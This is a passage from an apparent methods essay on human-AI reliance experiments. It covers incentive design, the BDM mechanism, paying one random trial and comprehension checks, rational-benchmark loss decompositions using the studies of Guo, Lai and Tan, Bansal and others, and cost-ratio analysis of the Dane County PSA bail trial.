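
To show that the bids were too low, researchers would need to know how often the tool succeeds with participants' own prompts and what the effort is worth to them. It would be simpler to give the tool prewritten prompts and select the new diagrams at random from the same set as the demonstrations, so that participants would be buying what they had seen demonstrated.

Some participants may also misunderstand the bidding. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott (2012) asked people to value a card that they could exchange for $2 in cash. Everyone should have answered $2, but not everyone did, and the researchers traced the errors to people who had misunderstood the procedure. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. The suspected mistake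 is thinking that buyers pay their own bid, as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. Someone who believes this should bid less than the full value, and exactly half of it if all prices up to the reward are equally likely.

If every participant in the diagram study had made this mistake, average bids would have been about 22, 17 and 12 cents, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. Anthis and colleagues gave a short tutorial on the method, and no participant reported being confused, but people who misread a rule often don't realise it. A better test is to have participants first bid on a ticket that is certain to pay 50 cents, because anyone who bids 25 cents has misunderstood the method.

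Researchers can also replace the bid with a list of simple choices, such as "Would you use the AI if it cost 10 cents? 15 cents? 20 cents?", and carry out one of the answers at random. In theory this is the same method, but participants only have to decide whether each price is worth paying. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews ways to test whether people answer truthfully with either form.

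### Paying for one trial chosen at random

Most reliance experiments have many trials, and paying for all of them can distort the answers. In an example from Ohio State University, people choose between an apple and a left shoe, and between a banana and a right shoe. Most people prefer the fruit in each case. But if they receive everything they choose, the best choices are the two shoes, which make a pair.

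AI advice can create a similar problem. Suppose participants think that an unfamiliar AI is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and that they are right 65% of the time on their own. The AI would be right 70% of the time on average, so following it is the better choice on any single trial. But if all 20 trials pay, always following it would give them either about 18 correct answers or about 10. A cautious participant might follow it on only half of the trials to avoid getting only about 10 right, and the researcher would record ten cases of underreliance.

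The usual solution is to pay for one trial, which the computer picks at random after the last answer. If a correct answer on that trial wins a fixed prize, a participant who always follows the AI has a 70% chance of winning, and one who follows it half the time has a 67.5% chance. Spreading the risk no longer helps, because there is only one prize.

*Incentives in Experiments* (Healy, Azrieli and Chambers, 2018) shows that paying for one random choice works under a weak assumption: participants avoid choices that are never better and sometimes worse. Someone who prefers a banana to a right shoe gains nothing by choosing the shoe. If that question counts, they get something they like less, and if the other question counts, their choice makes no difference. Without further assumptions about preferences, paying for one random choice is essentially the only method that guarantees truthful answers.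 Paying for every choice also works if the rewards aren't worth more together than separately, as a left and a right shoe are.

When each trial pays only a few cents, most people have little reason to spread their risk, so paying for every answer probably does little harm. But paying for one randomly chosen answer allows a larger reward on the same budget. With 20 trials and $2 per person, a study can pay 10 cents for every correct answer, or $2 if the chosen answer is correct. The average payment for a correct answer is the same, but participants may take the larger sum more seriously. Very small rewards can even lower performance. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who earned a small amount for IQ questions did worse than people who earned nothing for them.

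If participants learn the outcomes as they go, trials aren't independent, even with random payment. It may be worthwhile for participants to follow an unfamiliar AI early on to find out how good it is, even when their own answer is more likely to be right. Researchers who want to judge each decision separately should withhold the results until the end.

### Checking that participants understand

Hullman and colleagues point out that every test for a bias also tests whether people understood the task. If participants follow an AI's advice too often, they may trust it too much, or they may have missed the sentence about the penalty for a wrong answer.

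Higher pay doesn't necessarily improve understanding. Gneezy reports a study by Enke and colleagues in which about 20% of participants solved a well-known logic puzzle when it was about cards and colours, and about 60% solved it when it was about checking drinking ages in a bar. Raising the reward from nothing to several months' salary made no significant difference in either case. Familiar wording is therefore worth trying, although a familiar setting such as a hospital may lead participants to apply their own views about which errors are worse.

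Good comprehension questions ask participants to work out a consequence of the rules. In the bidding task, a researcher could ask, "You bid 30 cents and the price is 20 cents. How much do you pay?" Someone who answers 30 has made the mistake Cason and Plott suspected. Participants who get a question wrong can read an explanation and try again. Researchers should ask these questions before assigning people to conditions. If they exclude people after assignment and one condition is harder to understand, the remaining groups may differ in ability as well as in what they saw.

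### Keeping the promise

In two experiments described earlier, researchers announced a bonus for good work and then paid it to everyone. Gneezy discusses a similar case, in which a researcher promises $10 if a coin lands heads, never tosses it, and tells all participants that they won. He considers this deception even though participants benefit.

The harm comes in later experiments, because people who discover that everyone received the "performance bonus" have reason to treat the next bonus as a flat payment. The next researcher won't know who thinks this way. In a study Gneezy cites, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants and told them so afterwards. Fewer of those people came back for a second study, and many who did behaved differently in it. Another review found little evidence that the damage spreads to other researchers' studies.

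Gneezy thinks a strict ban on deception is hard to justify online, where the same people also take part in psychology studies that mislead them. He would allow some misleading omissions there but no outright lies. A false payment rule is an outright lie, so it fails even this looser test. It is also easy to avoid, because researchers who feel that a bonus is unfair to weaker participants can raise the basic payment for everyone.

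### An experiment from instructions to payment

The flight study from earlier sections can be fully specified as an experiment on whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI. The researchers set the penalty for booking a late flight at three times the penalty for turning down a punctual one, so participants should turn down any flight with more than a 25% chance of delay. Participants can now rely on the AI too much, which was impossible in the original version with equal penalties.

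Each participant sees 20 past flights of three kinds. Every flight comes with the AI's prediction and a rating that shows how often such predictions were right. A participant starts with 100 lottery tickets for a prize, and the last two columns show the average number of tickets lost with each choice.

| AI's prediction and rating | Flights | Chance of delay | Tickets lost by booking | Tickets lost by turning down |
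|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No delay", right 90 times in 100 | 8 | 10% | **9** | 27 |
| "No delay", right 60 times in 100 | 8 | 40% | 36 | **18** |
| "Delay", right 70 times in 100 | 4 | 70% | 63 | **9** |

The researchers decide how many flights to show for each combination of prediction and rating, and then pick them at random from all the flights with that combination. The ratings are therefore accurate for the flights participants see. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers simulate the study to check that good decisions earn noticeably more than bad ones.

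Participants learn the following at each step:

1. **Basic payment.** They will receive $3 for about 15 minutes, whatever they answer, and can win another $5 depending on their decisions.
2. **Task.** They will see 20 real flights and choose to book each one or turn it down. The airline has already recorded whether each flight was late, so their choice can't affect it.
3. **Bonus.** After the last decision, the computer will pick one flight at random. They start with 100 tickets for that flight, and lose 90 if they booked it and it was late, or 30 if they turned it down and it was on time. The computer then draws a number from 1 to 100, and they win the $5 if the number is no higher than the number of tickets they have left.
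4. **AI.** It learned from other flights. A rating of "60 times in 100" means that, of past flights with this prediction and rating, 60 in 100 turned out as predicted. The rating already takes into account every flight detail on the screen.
5. **Questions.** How many tickets are left if you book a flight and it is late? (Ten.) If the AI predicts "no delay" and is right 60 times in 100, how many such flights in 100 are late? (Forty.) Anyone who gets one wrong sees an explanation and tries again. The computer then assigns each person to see explanations or not.
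6. **Decisions.** They see each flight's details, the AI's prediction and its rating. Half of them also see which details most affected the prediction, and learn that the rating already reflects these. Nobody sees any outcomes yet.
7. **Result.** The screen shows the chosen flight, their decision, whether it was late, their remaining tickets and the number drawn. The researchers pay exactly what the rule says.

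Participants earn tickets for a single prize because some people dislike risk. However cautious they are, they should all want the best chance of winning it. Tickets may not work perfectly, since Danz and colleagues found that many people don't pick the gamble with the best overall chance. The researchers could check whether their participants do by adding a few flights with a stated chance of delay and no AI.

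The researchers use the tickets to judge decisions. Someone who books a flight with a "no delay" prediction that is right 60 times in 100 has relied on the AI too much, even if the flight turns out to be on time. Someone who turns down a flight with a "no delay" prediction that is right 90 times in 100 has relied on it too little, and so has someone who books a flight that the AI predicts will be late. These judgments are the same with and without explanations, because the explanations don't change the chance of delay.

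Researchers should publish the full instructions that participants saw, because readers need the wording to tell what the best decision was. Kaur and colleagues offer a template for reporting a study's purpose, basic payment and bonus, but it has no place for that wording.

This experiment can show whether people weigh a stated probability correctly against stated costs, but not whether they would notice an unreliable AI on their own, because the ratings already indicate how reliable it is. To study that, the researchers could replace the ratings with the AI's predictions and the true outcomes for a large set of past flights, and judge each participant's decisions by what those examples support.

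## Measuring lost payoff against a rational decision-maker

In the flight experiment above, researchers can tell whether each choice was the best one available. They will usually also want to know how much the poor choices reduced participants' payoffs, and whether participants followed the AI too often, too rarely or on the wrong flights. Guo and colleagues' framework for answering these questions compares participants' average score with that of a perfectly rational person who faces the same cases and must submit either the participant's own answer or the AI's.

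### A worked example

Suppose a participant judges 100 yes/no cases alone, then gives a final answer to each after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. Each correct final answer earns one point. The participant and the AI agree on 60 cases, of which both get 50 right and 10 wrong. They disagree on the other 40.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Participant right | Participant follows the AI |
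|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Medium | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Low | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 14 | 20 |

The participant ignores the confidence display and follows the AI on half of the disagreements in each row, whether or not the AI is right. The participant therefore answers 20 of the disagreements correctly and scores $B=70$ overall.

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that someone's final answer $a$ is the AI's answer $y^{AI}$ when it differs from their own answer $y^{H}$:

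$$\gamma=\Pr(a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H})$$

This participant's reliance level is 20/40, or 50%.

The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always submitting the AI's answer or always submitting one's own:

$$R_{\varnothing}=\max\left\{E[S(y^{H},\theta)],\;E[S(y^{AI},\theta)]\right\}$$

The AI alone scores 50 + 26 = 76 and the participant alone scores 50 + 14 = 64, so the baseline is 76.

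The rational benchmark $R$ is the score of someone who knows the figures in the table and, for each signal, picks the answer with the higher expected score. This person follows the AI when its confidence is high or medium and otherwise keeps their own answer, for a score of 50 + 18 + 6 + 8 = 82. They follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 75%. The value of combining the two sources is $\Delta=R-R_{\varnothing}=6$ points.

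To find out why the participant fell short of 82, Guo and colleagues add a benchmark $R^{m}$ for a rational person who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did. With only 20 disagreements in which to follow the AI, a rational person would choose the 20 high-confidence cases, where the AI has its largest advantage. They would score 50 + 18 + 4 + 8 = 80. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

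$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^{m}}{\Delta}=\frac{82-80}{6}=33\%$$

$$\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^{m}-B}{\Delta}=\frac{80-70}{6}=167\%$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it on the wrong cases. Dividing by $\Delta$ makes studies with different payoffs comparable. The two losses add up to more than 100% here because the participant did worse than the baseline.

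### How one team can seem to rely too much and too little

A researcher who compares the participant's 70 points with the AI's 76 will conclude that the participant followed the AI too little. Another researcher might count the 30 wrong final answers and will conclude that the participant followed the AI too much, because 17 came from accepting wrong advice and 13 from rejecting right advice. Guo and colleagues noticed this contradiction in earlier studies.

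The 17 accepted errors are poor evidence of overreliance. In ten of them the participant was wrong as well, so no choice between the two answers could have helped. In another three, the AI's confidence was high or medium and following it was the best decision. Only four came from following the AI when the participant should not have. The participant underrelies by Guo and colleagues' definition, because 50% is below 75%. But the low rate accounts for only 2 of the 12 lost points, and the participant lost the other 10 by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow the AI.

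The loss is measured in points because a gap between two reliance levels can have very little effect on the payoff. If the AI and the participant were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, the participant would earn the same number of points on average at any reliance level from 0 to 100%.

The reliance loss of 2 points is what a *rational* person would lose by following the AI only half the time. But our participant can't tell good advice from bad, and would gain 3 points by following the AI in 75% of disagreements and 6 points by always following it. The best reliance level for this participant is therefore 100%, which counts as overreliance under the definition. Someone who follows the AI in 30 disagreements chosen at random has the appropriate reliance level and no reliance loss, but scores only 73. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that efforts to reduce one of the losses will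 probably change the other.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three experiments. In one, Lai and Tan (2018, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*) asked online workers to each judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers earned 5 cents per review, plus 2 cents for each correct answer. The AI was right on 87% of the reviews. Workers were right on 51.1% without help and on 74.6% when they saw the AI's prediction and its accuracy.

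The AI alone did better than the workers in every condition. It also did better than the rational person held to the workers' reliance levels, so workers followed the AI too rarely for even a perfect choice of when to follow it to make up the difference. But the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's own score. The AI was wrong on 13% of reviews, and people who perform near chance would be right on about half of those, so even someone who always knew whom to believe could add only about 7 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan's task could measure how far different displays lead people to defer to an AI, but it left little room for a person with an AI to do better than the AI alone.

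Reliance loss was similar whether workers saw the AI's accuracy or highlights of influential words, but discrimination loss was smaller when they saw the accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy statement helped workers recognise where the AI outperformed them. This seems doubtful, because every review came with the same accuracy figure. Workers may instead have used the figure to decide when to trust their own weaker guesses.

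In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could improve on the other. They gave 1,626 participants one of three tasks. On all three, people with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy over simply showing the AI's confidence. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, which the researchers interpreted as overreliance.

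One task that Guo and colleagues reanalysed used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Their scores were still far below the rational benchmark, and nearly all of the gap was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce discrimination loss or the loss from following the AI too often. Mishra and colleagues cite this experiment among several in which explanations made people accept more advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

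The reliance loss is small partly because of the design. When a person and an AI are about equally accurate, relying on the AI somewhat too much or too little lowers the payoff only slightly. Each LSAT question also has four options, so the participant and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, in which case it doesn't matter which of the two answers the participant submits. The result is still useful for choosing a remedy. A general warning to trust the AI less would have recovered few points, but helping participants spot the AI's errors could have recovered many.

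The third experiment comes from Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton's *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021). Participants read a defendant's profile and gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes/no prediction. Half saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other half answered first, then saw it and could revise their answers. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, and found that the yes/no answers did not follow from the probabilities by any fixed rule.

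Guo and colleagues scored both probabilities and yes/no answers with the quadratic rule and concluded that people were better at giving probabilities. The raw scores don't establish this, because under that rule an unsure person can expect a higher score from an honest probability than from a "yes" or "no". A comparison with unaided people is more informative. Probabilities given with the AI's help scored higher than unaided ones, but yes/no answers scored about the same with or without help. This may be because advice often moves a probability in the right direction without pushing it across 50%.

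The reanalysis also found that participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than the other group. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the right reliance level without helping them recognise which advice is good.

### How far to trust the benchmark

To calculate the rational benchmark, researchers need to know how often the AI and the participant are right for each signal. The invented data had only three signals, with at least ten disagreements for each. In real experiments the signal may include a whole hotel review, and researchers can't estimate from a single review how often the AI is right on similar ones.

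For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that treats the observed data as the complete truth, so if every case has its own signal, the rational decision-maker knows every outcome in advance. With the LSAT questions, the rational decision-maker would know every correct answer but have to submit either the participant's answer or the AI's. In the worked example, this would raise the rational decision-maker's score from 82 to 90, the reliance loss from 2 points to 6, and the discrimination loss from 10 to 14. The upper bound counts following the AI as a mistake whenever the AI turns out to be wrong, which is the outcome-based standard that the framework was meant to replace.

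Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a lower bound. They grouped similar signals, estimated the best choice for each group and checked the estimates on held-out data. A rational decision-maker limited to these groups can use only patterns that hold beyond the individual case. The main conclusions about all three experiments were the same with this bound, so discrimination loss is important in the LSAT task under either bound, though its size depends on which one is used.

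The difference between the two bounds can be large. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested 260 ways of routing questions to either people or an AI model. These methods' gains over the better of the two were small compared with those of an "oracle" that always picks the right source.

Even a well-estimated benchmark assumes knowledge that participants may not have. If the participant in the worked example had no way to learn how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, the 12 lost points are not evidence of poor reasoning.

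The framework also needs an answer that the person gave without the AI's influence. Lai and Tan put each worker in only one condition, so nobody judged the same review with and without the AI. An unaided answer has to come from other workers, and it may differ from what the aided worker would have said alone. The same is true of the participants in the re-arrest experiment who saw the AI's assessment from the start.

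Researchers cannot avoid this by using answers that people gave with AI assistance. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, groups with an AI assistant corrected fewer of the corresponding model's errors than groups without one, in both pairings tested. A benchmark based on the assisted answers would make people seem to have less to contribute than they do.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) raises a more basic objection with a theorem that a team whose final answer is always either the human's or the AI's can never achieve complementarity. Yet the rational person in the worked example scores 82 by choosing between two sources that score only 64 and 76. The theorem must therefore use a stricter standard than overall accuracy, such as beating the better answer on each case, which is impossible for a team that always chooses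 one of the two answers.

### When the best answer is neither of the two

Restricting the decision to two answers rules out some of the benefits of combining information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. Based on one flag alone, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, but the chance rises to 83.1% if both flag the patient.

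Suppose treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 50%. Neither the doctor nor the AI, acting alone, should ever treat anyone, so a person who could only choose between their decisions would never treat anyone either. In a population of a million, someone who combined the flags would treat about 590 people, 490 of whom would have the disease. If missing a case and treating a healthy person are equally bad, combining the flags reduces errors from 1,000 to about 610.

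Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI assistance into what the AI could add and what people lose by misusing it:

$$\text{reduction in loss}=\underbrace{v(A\mid H)}_{\text{new information from the AI}}-\underbrace{\text{penalty}}_{\text{imperfect use}}$$

The first term is how much a rational person who already had the human's information would improve by also getting the AI's information. If the penalty is larger than this improvement, people do worse with the AI than without it. The equation holds for squared error and a family of similar loss functions.

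They pay particular attention to people who treat the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. Suppose a person estimates a quantity from four equally precise clues and background knowledge worth one more clue. The AI's estimate is the average of two clues. If a single clue has an average squared error of 1, the person's average squared error without the AI is 0.200.

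| Clues the AI shares with the person | Error with correct use of the AI | Error if the person treats its clues as new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.167 | 0.184 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.200 | 0.224 |

When the AI has only clues that the person has already seen, its advice adds no information, and a person who counts those clues twice makes a worse estimate. An AI can therefore score well on its own and still be a poor adviser for experts who use the same evidence. This result is theoretical and assumes that people don't adjust at all for the overlap.

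The researchers behind the reliance framework have also dropped the restriction to two answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a signal $V$ could add to the information already contained in someone's decisions $D$:

$$\text{complementary value}=R(D\cup V)-R(D)$$

$R(D)$ is the best score a rational person could get by seeing only the decisions, and $R(D\cup V)$ is the best score they could get by also seeing the signal. Researchers can use the measure to study either what the AI adds to human judgment or what people add to the AI's.

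To test it, they asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers labeled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants could make little use of them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first so that both had an average error of about 14%. By their measure, the six-feature AI could reduce the error remaining after participants' own estimates by 4.61 percentage points, and the four-feature AI by 2.00.

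Participants' errors fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature AI and 5.96 with the four-feature one. This order was predicted, but the difference is small and the uncertainty intervals overlap. The gap was larger with a new type of explanation that highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked. With it, errors fell by 6.94 and 5.31 points. If the groups were of similar size, these averages imply that the four-feature AI helped slightly more without the highlights, reducing errors by about 6.3 points compared with 5.9. The extra information seems to have helped only when participants could see where it came from.

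A reanalysis of a study with 5,524 participants shows how much information people can leave unused. The participants judged whether videos were real or AI-generated fakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the experiment, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. People's judgments after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

### Four places to lose points

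Discrimination loss shows that people followed the AI on the wrong cases, but not why. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman and colleagues split the shortfall into four losses, according to the step at which each arises. The table applies these to a flight that the AI predicts will be late. One flight in ten is late, the AI has 80% sensitivity and specificity, and booking a late flight loses three times as much payoff as turning down a punctual one. Given the AI's prediction, the chance of delay is 31%, which is above the 25% threshold for turning a flight down, so participants should turn this one down.

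| Loss | What goes wrong | A participant who books the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Prior loss | They start from the wrong probabilities | Thinks one flight in 20 is late, and calculates a 17% chance of delay |
| Receiver loss | They don't take in the signal | Overlooks the AI's warning, and stays at 10% |
| Updating loss | They combine the prior and signal incorrectly | Knows all the figures, but raises the chance only to 15% |
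| Optimisation loss | They choose the wrong action for their belief | Correctly believes 31%, but books because the flight will probably be on time |

All four participants book the same flight and lose the same amount on average. A researcher could tell them apart only by asking each one how common delays are, what the AI predicted and how likely this flight is to be late.

So far no experiment has measured all four losses together. Some isolate one loss by removing the others. Esponda and colleagues gave some participants the base rate and the accuracy of a simple signal, so any loss from wrong beliefs after the signal was mostly updating loss. Danz and colleagues told participants the probability they then had to report, so any loss from false reports was mostly optimisation loss.

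Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, separate receiver loss from other losses without asking participants extra questions. They treat participants' answers as a signal and calculate what a rational person could earn by seeing only those answers. Suppose a participant reports a 5% chance of delay for flights that are late 10% of the time, and 20% for flights that are late 40% of the time. With a threshold of 25%, this participant would book every flight, including those they should turn down. But their reports distinguish the two groups, so they must have taken in the information and gone wrong later. If they had reported 20% for every flight, nobody could tell the groups apart from the reports, and the shortfall would count as receiver loss.

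This method corrects any consistent mistake, so it cannot distinguish a wrong prior from poor updating or a badly chosen action. It also works poorly with yes/no answers, because many beliefs lead to the same answer.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Alex Kale and others, in which participants saw charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores. They decided whether to pay for a new player and estimated how likely the team was to score higher with that player. Their decisions were close to the best possible. Their estimates looked poor but did much better after recalibration, so participants had understood the charts but had trouble expressing what they knew as the probability the researchers asked for.

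### Simulating the study before running it

Researchers can calculate the baseline and the benchmark before recruiting anyone. The difference between them is the most that participants can gain by paying attention. Wu and colleagues give an example in which participants see a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a parking lot. Salting when it doesn't freeze loses 10 points, and failing to salt when it does freeze loses 100. The four possible forecasts are equally common and imply a 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9% chance of freezing.

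A rational person who never looks at the forecast should leave the lot unsalted, because the average chance of frost is 8%, below the threshold of 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%. This loses 7.96 points on average. Someone who reads the forecast should salt after the two forecasts that imply the highest chances of frost, which loses 5.69 points on average. If participants earn $1 per decision plus or minus a cent for each point, reading the forecast raises their average pay by only 2.5%, from 92.0 to 94.3 cents, so those who find it tiresome have little reason to read it.

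Real experiments have the same problem. Wu and colleagues reanalysed a 2018 study by Fernandes and others, where participants used bus arrival forecasts to decide when to leave for the stop. Across 40 decisions, using the forecasts perfectly raised expected pay by less than 10% in each of the three versions of the task, and by about 4 cents in one of them. The original study reported that, with the best display, more than 95% of decisions earned at least 80% of the optimal payoff. But a rational person who always left at the same time, without looking at any forecast, would have earned 90% to 96% of the optimum on average.

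A reliance study needs a further check because participants can also do well by always following the AI. Researchers can run a small pilot to measure people's accuracy without the AI, then calculate the scores of each fixed policy and the rational benchmark. In Lai and Tan's experiment, this check would have shown in advance that people could add little to an AI with 87% accuracy.

The flight experiment in the previous section has a similar weakness. A participant who turns down every flight without reading anything, or who follows every AI prediction and ignores the ratings, loses 19.8 tickets on average and has an 80.2% chance of winning the $5 prize. Using every rating correctly raises that chance to 87.4%, so careful reading adds an average of 36 cents to the roughly $7 that participants can expect without it. Raising the prize to $7 and lowering the basic payment from $3 to $1.40 would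 increase this reward to 50 cents at about the same total cost, but participants who didn't win would earn only $1.40 for 15 minutes' work.

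## When the real costs are unknown or disputed

Most of the fixes described so far require researchers to specify how bad each error is. A common objection is that nobody can do this for doctors, judges or ordinary users. A doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis may be weighing the patient's fears, the hospital's waiting list and the risk of a lawsuit. If an experiment replaces these concerns with 10 cents per correct answer, researchers may learn how people play an artificial game but little about how doctors practise medicine.

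### Are vague goals more realistic?

Researchers who accept this objection often leave the payoffs unstated and expect participants to act as they would in real life. Hullman and colleagues reply that people who judge flights on a screen have no real stake in the flights, so they have to make up a goal. Hullman develops this reply in *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, a follow-up to the blog post where she first defined a decision problem.

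In a later post, Hullman points out that nothing supports some researchers' hope that the mix of goals participants make up will resemble the mix in the world. Suppose nine in ten doctors fear a missed disease more than a false alarm, but half of the participants treat the experiment as a quiz in which all mistakes are equal. The average answer would then match neither the doctors' decisions nor those of people who weigh all mistakes equally.

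Hullman suggests that researchers who are unsure whether their task is clear enough imagine a participant who cares only about the reward but doesn't know how to earn it on a particular question. This person might guess what the researcher wants, answer at random or let a three-year-old choose. If researchers wouldn't want to interpret those answers, they shouldn't interpret real participants' answers either.

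The payment experiments described earlier show that knowing the payoffs often changes how people rely on AI. This weakens another defence of vague tasks, which is that people act the same whether or not they know the payoffs. Hullman's reply to that defence would hold even if it were true. Researchers can treat a poor answer as a failed attempt to reach the goal only if participants know the goal, because otherwise the answer could be a good attempt at something else.

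In the comments on the first post, a decision researcher named Fintan objected that some sensible tasks have no right answer. He might ask people to rank CVs for a job without knowing the correct ranking himself. Hullman answered that recruiters who rank CVs for a real vacancy want to hire the best person, and that a researcher who watches them is doing useful descriptive work. If there were no vacancy and no instructions, she would call the results uninterpretable. That goes a little too far, because a randomised experiment could still show whether an AI's summaries of the CVs change the rankings.

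Some cases in medicine are harder. A researcher who studies patients whose condition suddenly worsens commented on the later post that the possible responses range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling a resuscitation team. The true state is also hard to establish, because a patient who responds to treatment never has the crisis that the model predicted. A bonus scheme doesn't solve that problem, but researchers can describe what doctors do with such a model, or test doctors on a narrower question that has an answer.

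### When a clear task is useless

The invented voting study in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* shows that the reply to the realism objection also has a limit. Participants earn 25 cents whenever their assigned candidate wins a simulated election, but their votes don't affect the result. The researchers want to know whether a table, a still graphic or an animation of the forecast leads to the best decisions about voting. People who see the animation respond most to how close the race is, so the researchers declare it the best display.

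The conclusion doesn't follow, because voting neither costs nor earns anything, so no answer is better than another.

Hullman and colleagues repair the payoffs by charging 25 cents for a vote and raising the prize for a win to 50 cents:

| | Candidate loses | Candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Do not vote | $0 | $0.50 |
| Vote | −$0.25 | $0.25 |

Voting now loses 25 cents whatever happens, so no one who understands the simulation should vote. The problem is well defined, but the share of people who vote now measures confusion about the instructions, not political engagement.

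Even if votes counted in the simulation, the study still wouldn't answer the original question. Many people vote because they would feel like bad citizens if they didn't, and a researcher can't create that feeling with instructions. Splitting the study in two would be more useful. Participants could report each candidate's chance of winning, and the researchers could score these reports with a proper scoring rule to test how well each display communicates the forecast. The researchers could then ask separately whether people would vote, and describe the answers without scoring them as right or wrong.

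Experiments on reliance on AI can remove the motive they should be studying. If doctors follow an AI mainly because they fear being blamed for ignoring it, an anonymous experiment that pays for accuracy removes that fear.

### Objections to the standard

Other critics accept stated payoffs but reject expected utility as the standard for judging decisions. Hullman and colleagues allow other standards, but the choice can matter a great deal. One alternative judges each action by its worst possible result. Under the unequal flight payoffs, a participant can lose 1 point by booking but at most half a point by not booking, so they should never book. Every acceptance of the AI's "no delay" would then be overreliance, even with a 1% chance of delay. Few people would want that standard for flights, though some might want it for a nuclear plant.

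Some standards can be applied without specifying payoffs. Fintan described a study in which he asked people for the probability that Greece would leave the EU by 2020, that the UK would, that both would, and that at least one would. The first two probabilities should have the same sum as the last two, regardless of what happens or what anyone wants. He found that people's answers reliably followed this rule. A researcher could use the same check to test whether an AI's advice makes people's probabilities less consistent. But consistent probabilities can still be wrong, so the check can't show whether people gave the advice the right weight.

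Fintan also worried that researchers who give participants goals will exclude those who don't pursue them, leaving only those who behave as the theory predicts. This is a real danger if researchers exclude people because of their decisions, but a much smaller one if they exclude people only for failing questions about the rules asked before the first trial.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a broader concern, "value collapse", in which a clear, simple target can crowd out the richer and more varied values that people had before. For example, if every study of diagnostic AI pays for accuracy, designers may build for accuracy and neglect the patient's fears. Hullman and colleagues reply that vague instructions produce varied guesses rather than varied values. This is a good defence of any single experiment, but a whole field could still copy one convenient scoring rule. Reporting what the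 results would mean under other values helps address that risk.

### Results over a range of costs

Researchers who can't agree on one cost ratio can calculate the result for many. Suppose a court randomly assigns 2,000 defendants to two groups, and the judges see an algorithm's recommendation in only one of them:

| | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 580 |
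| Released, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Detained | 250 | 280 |

The algorithm led to ten fewer misses. The number of false alarms is harder to find, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment solves part of it. About the same number of people in each group would have committed no crime if released, and judges with the algorithm released 20 fewer of them, so they must have detained 20 more. The verdict changes where the two effects cancel out:

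$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}}=\frac{\text{extra false alarms}}{\text{misses avoided}}=\frac{20}{10}=2$$

The algorithm helped if a crime by a released defendant is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary detention, and did harm otherwise. Readers who disagree about the costs can still agree on this threshold.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this reasoning in a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases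 in the trial. The percentages below are calculated from counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set bail when the PSA recommended bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set bail when the PSA recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
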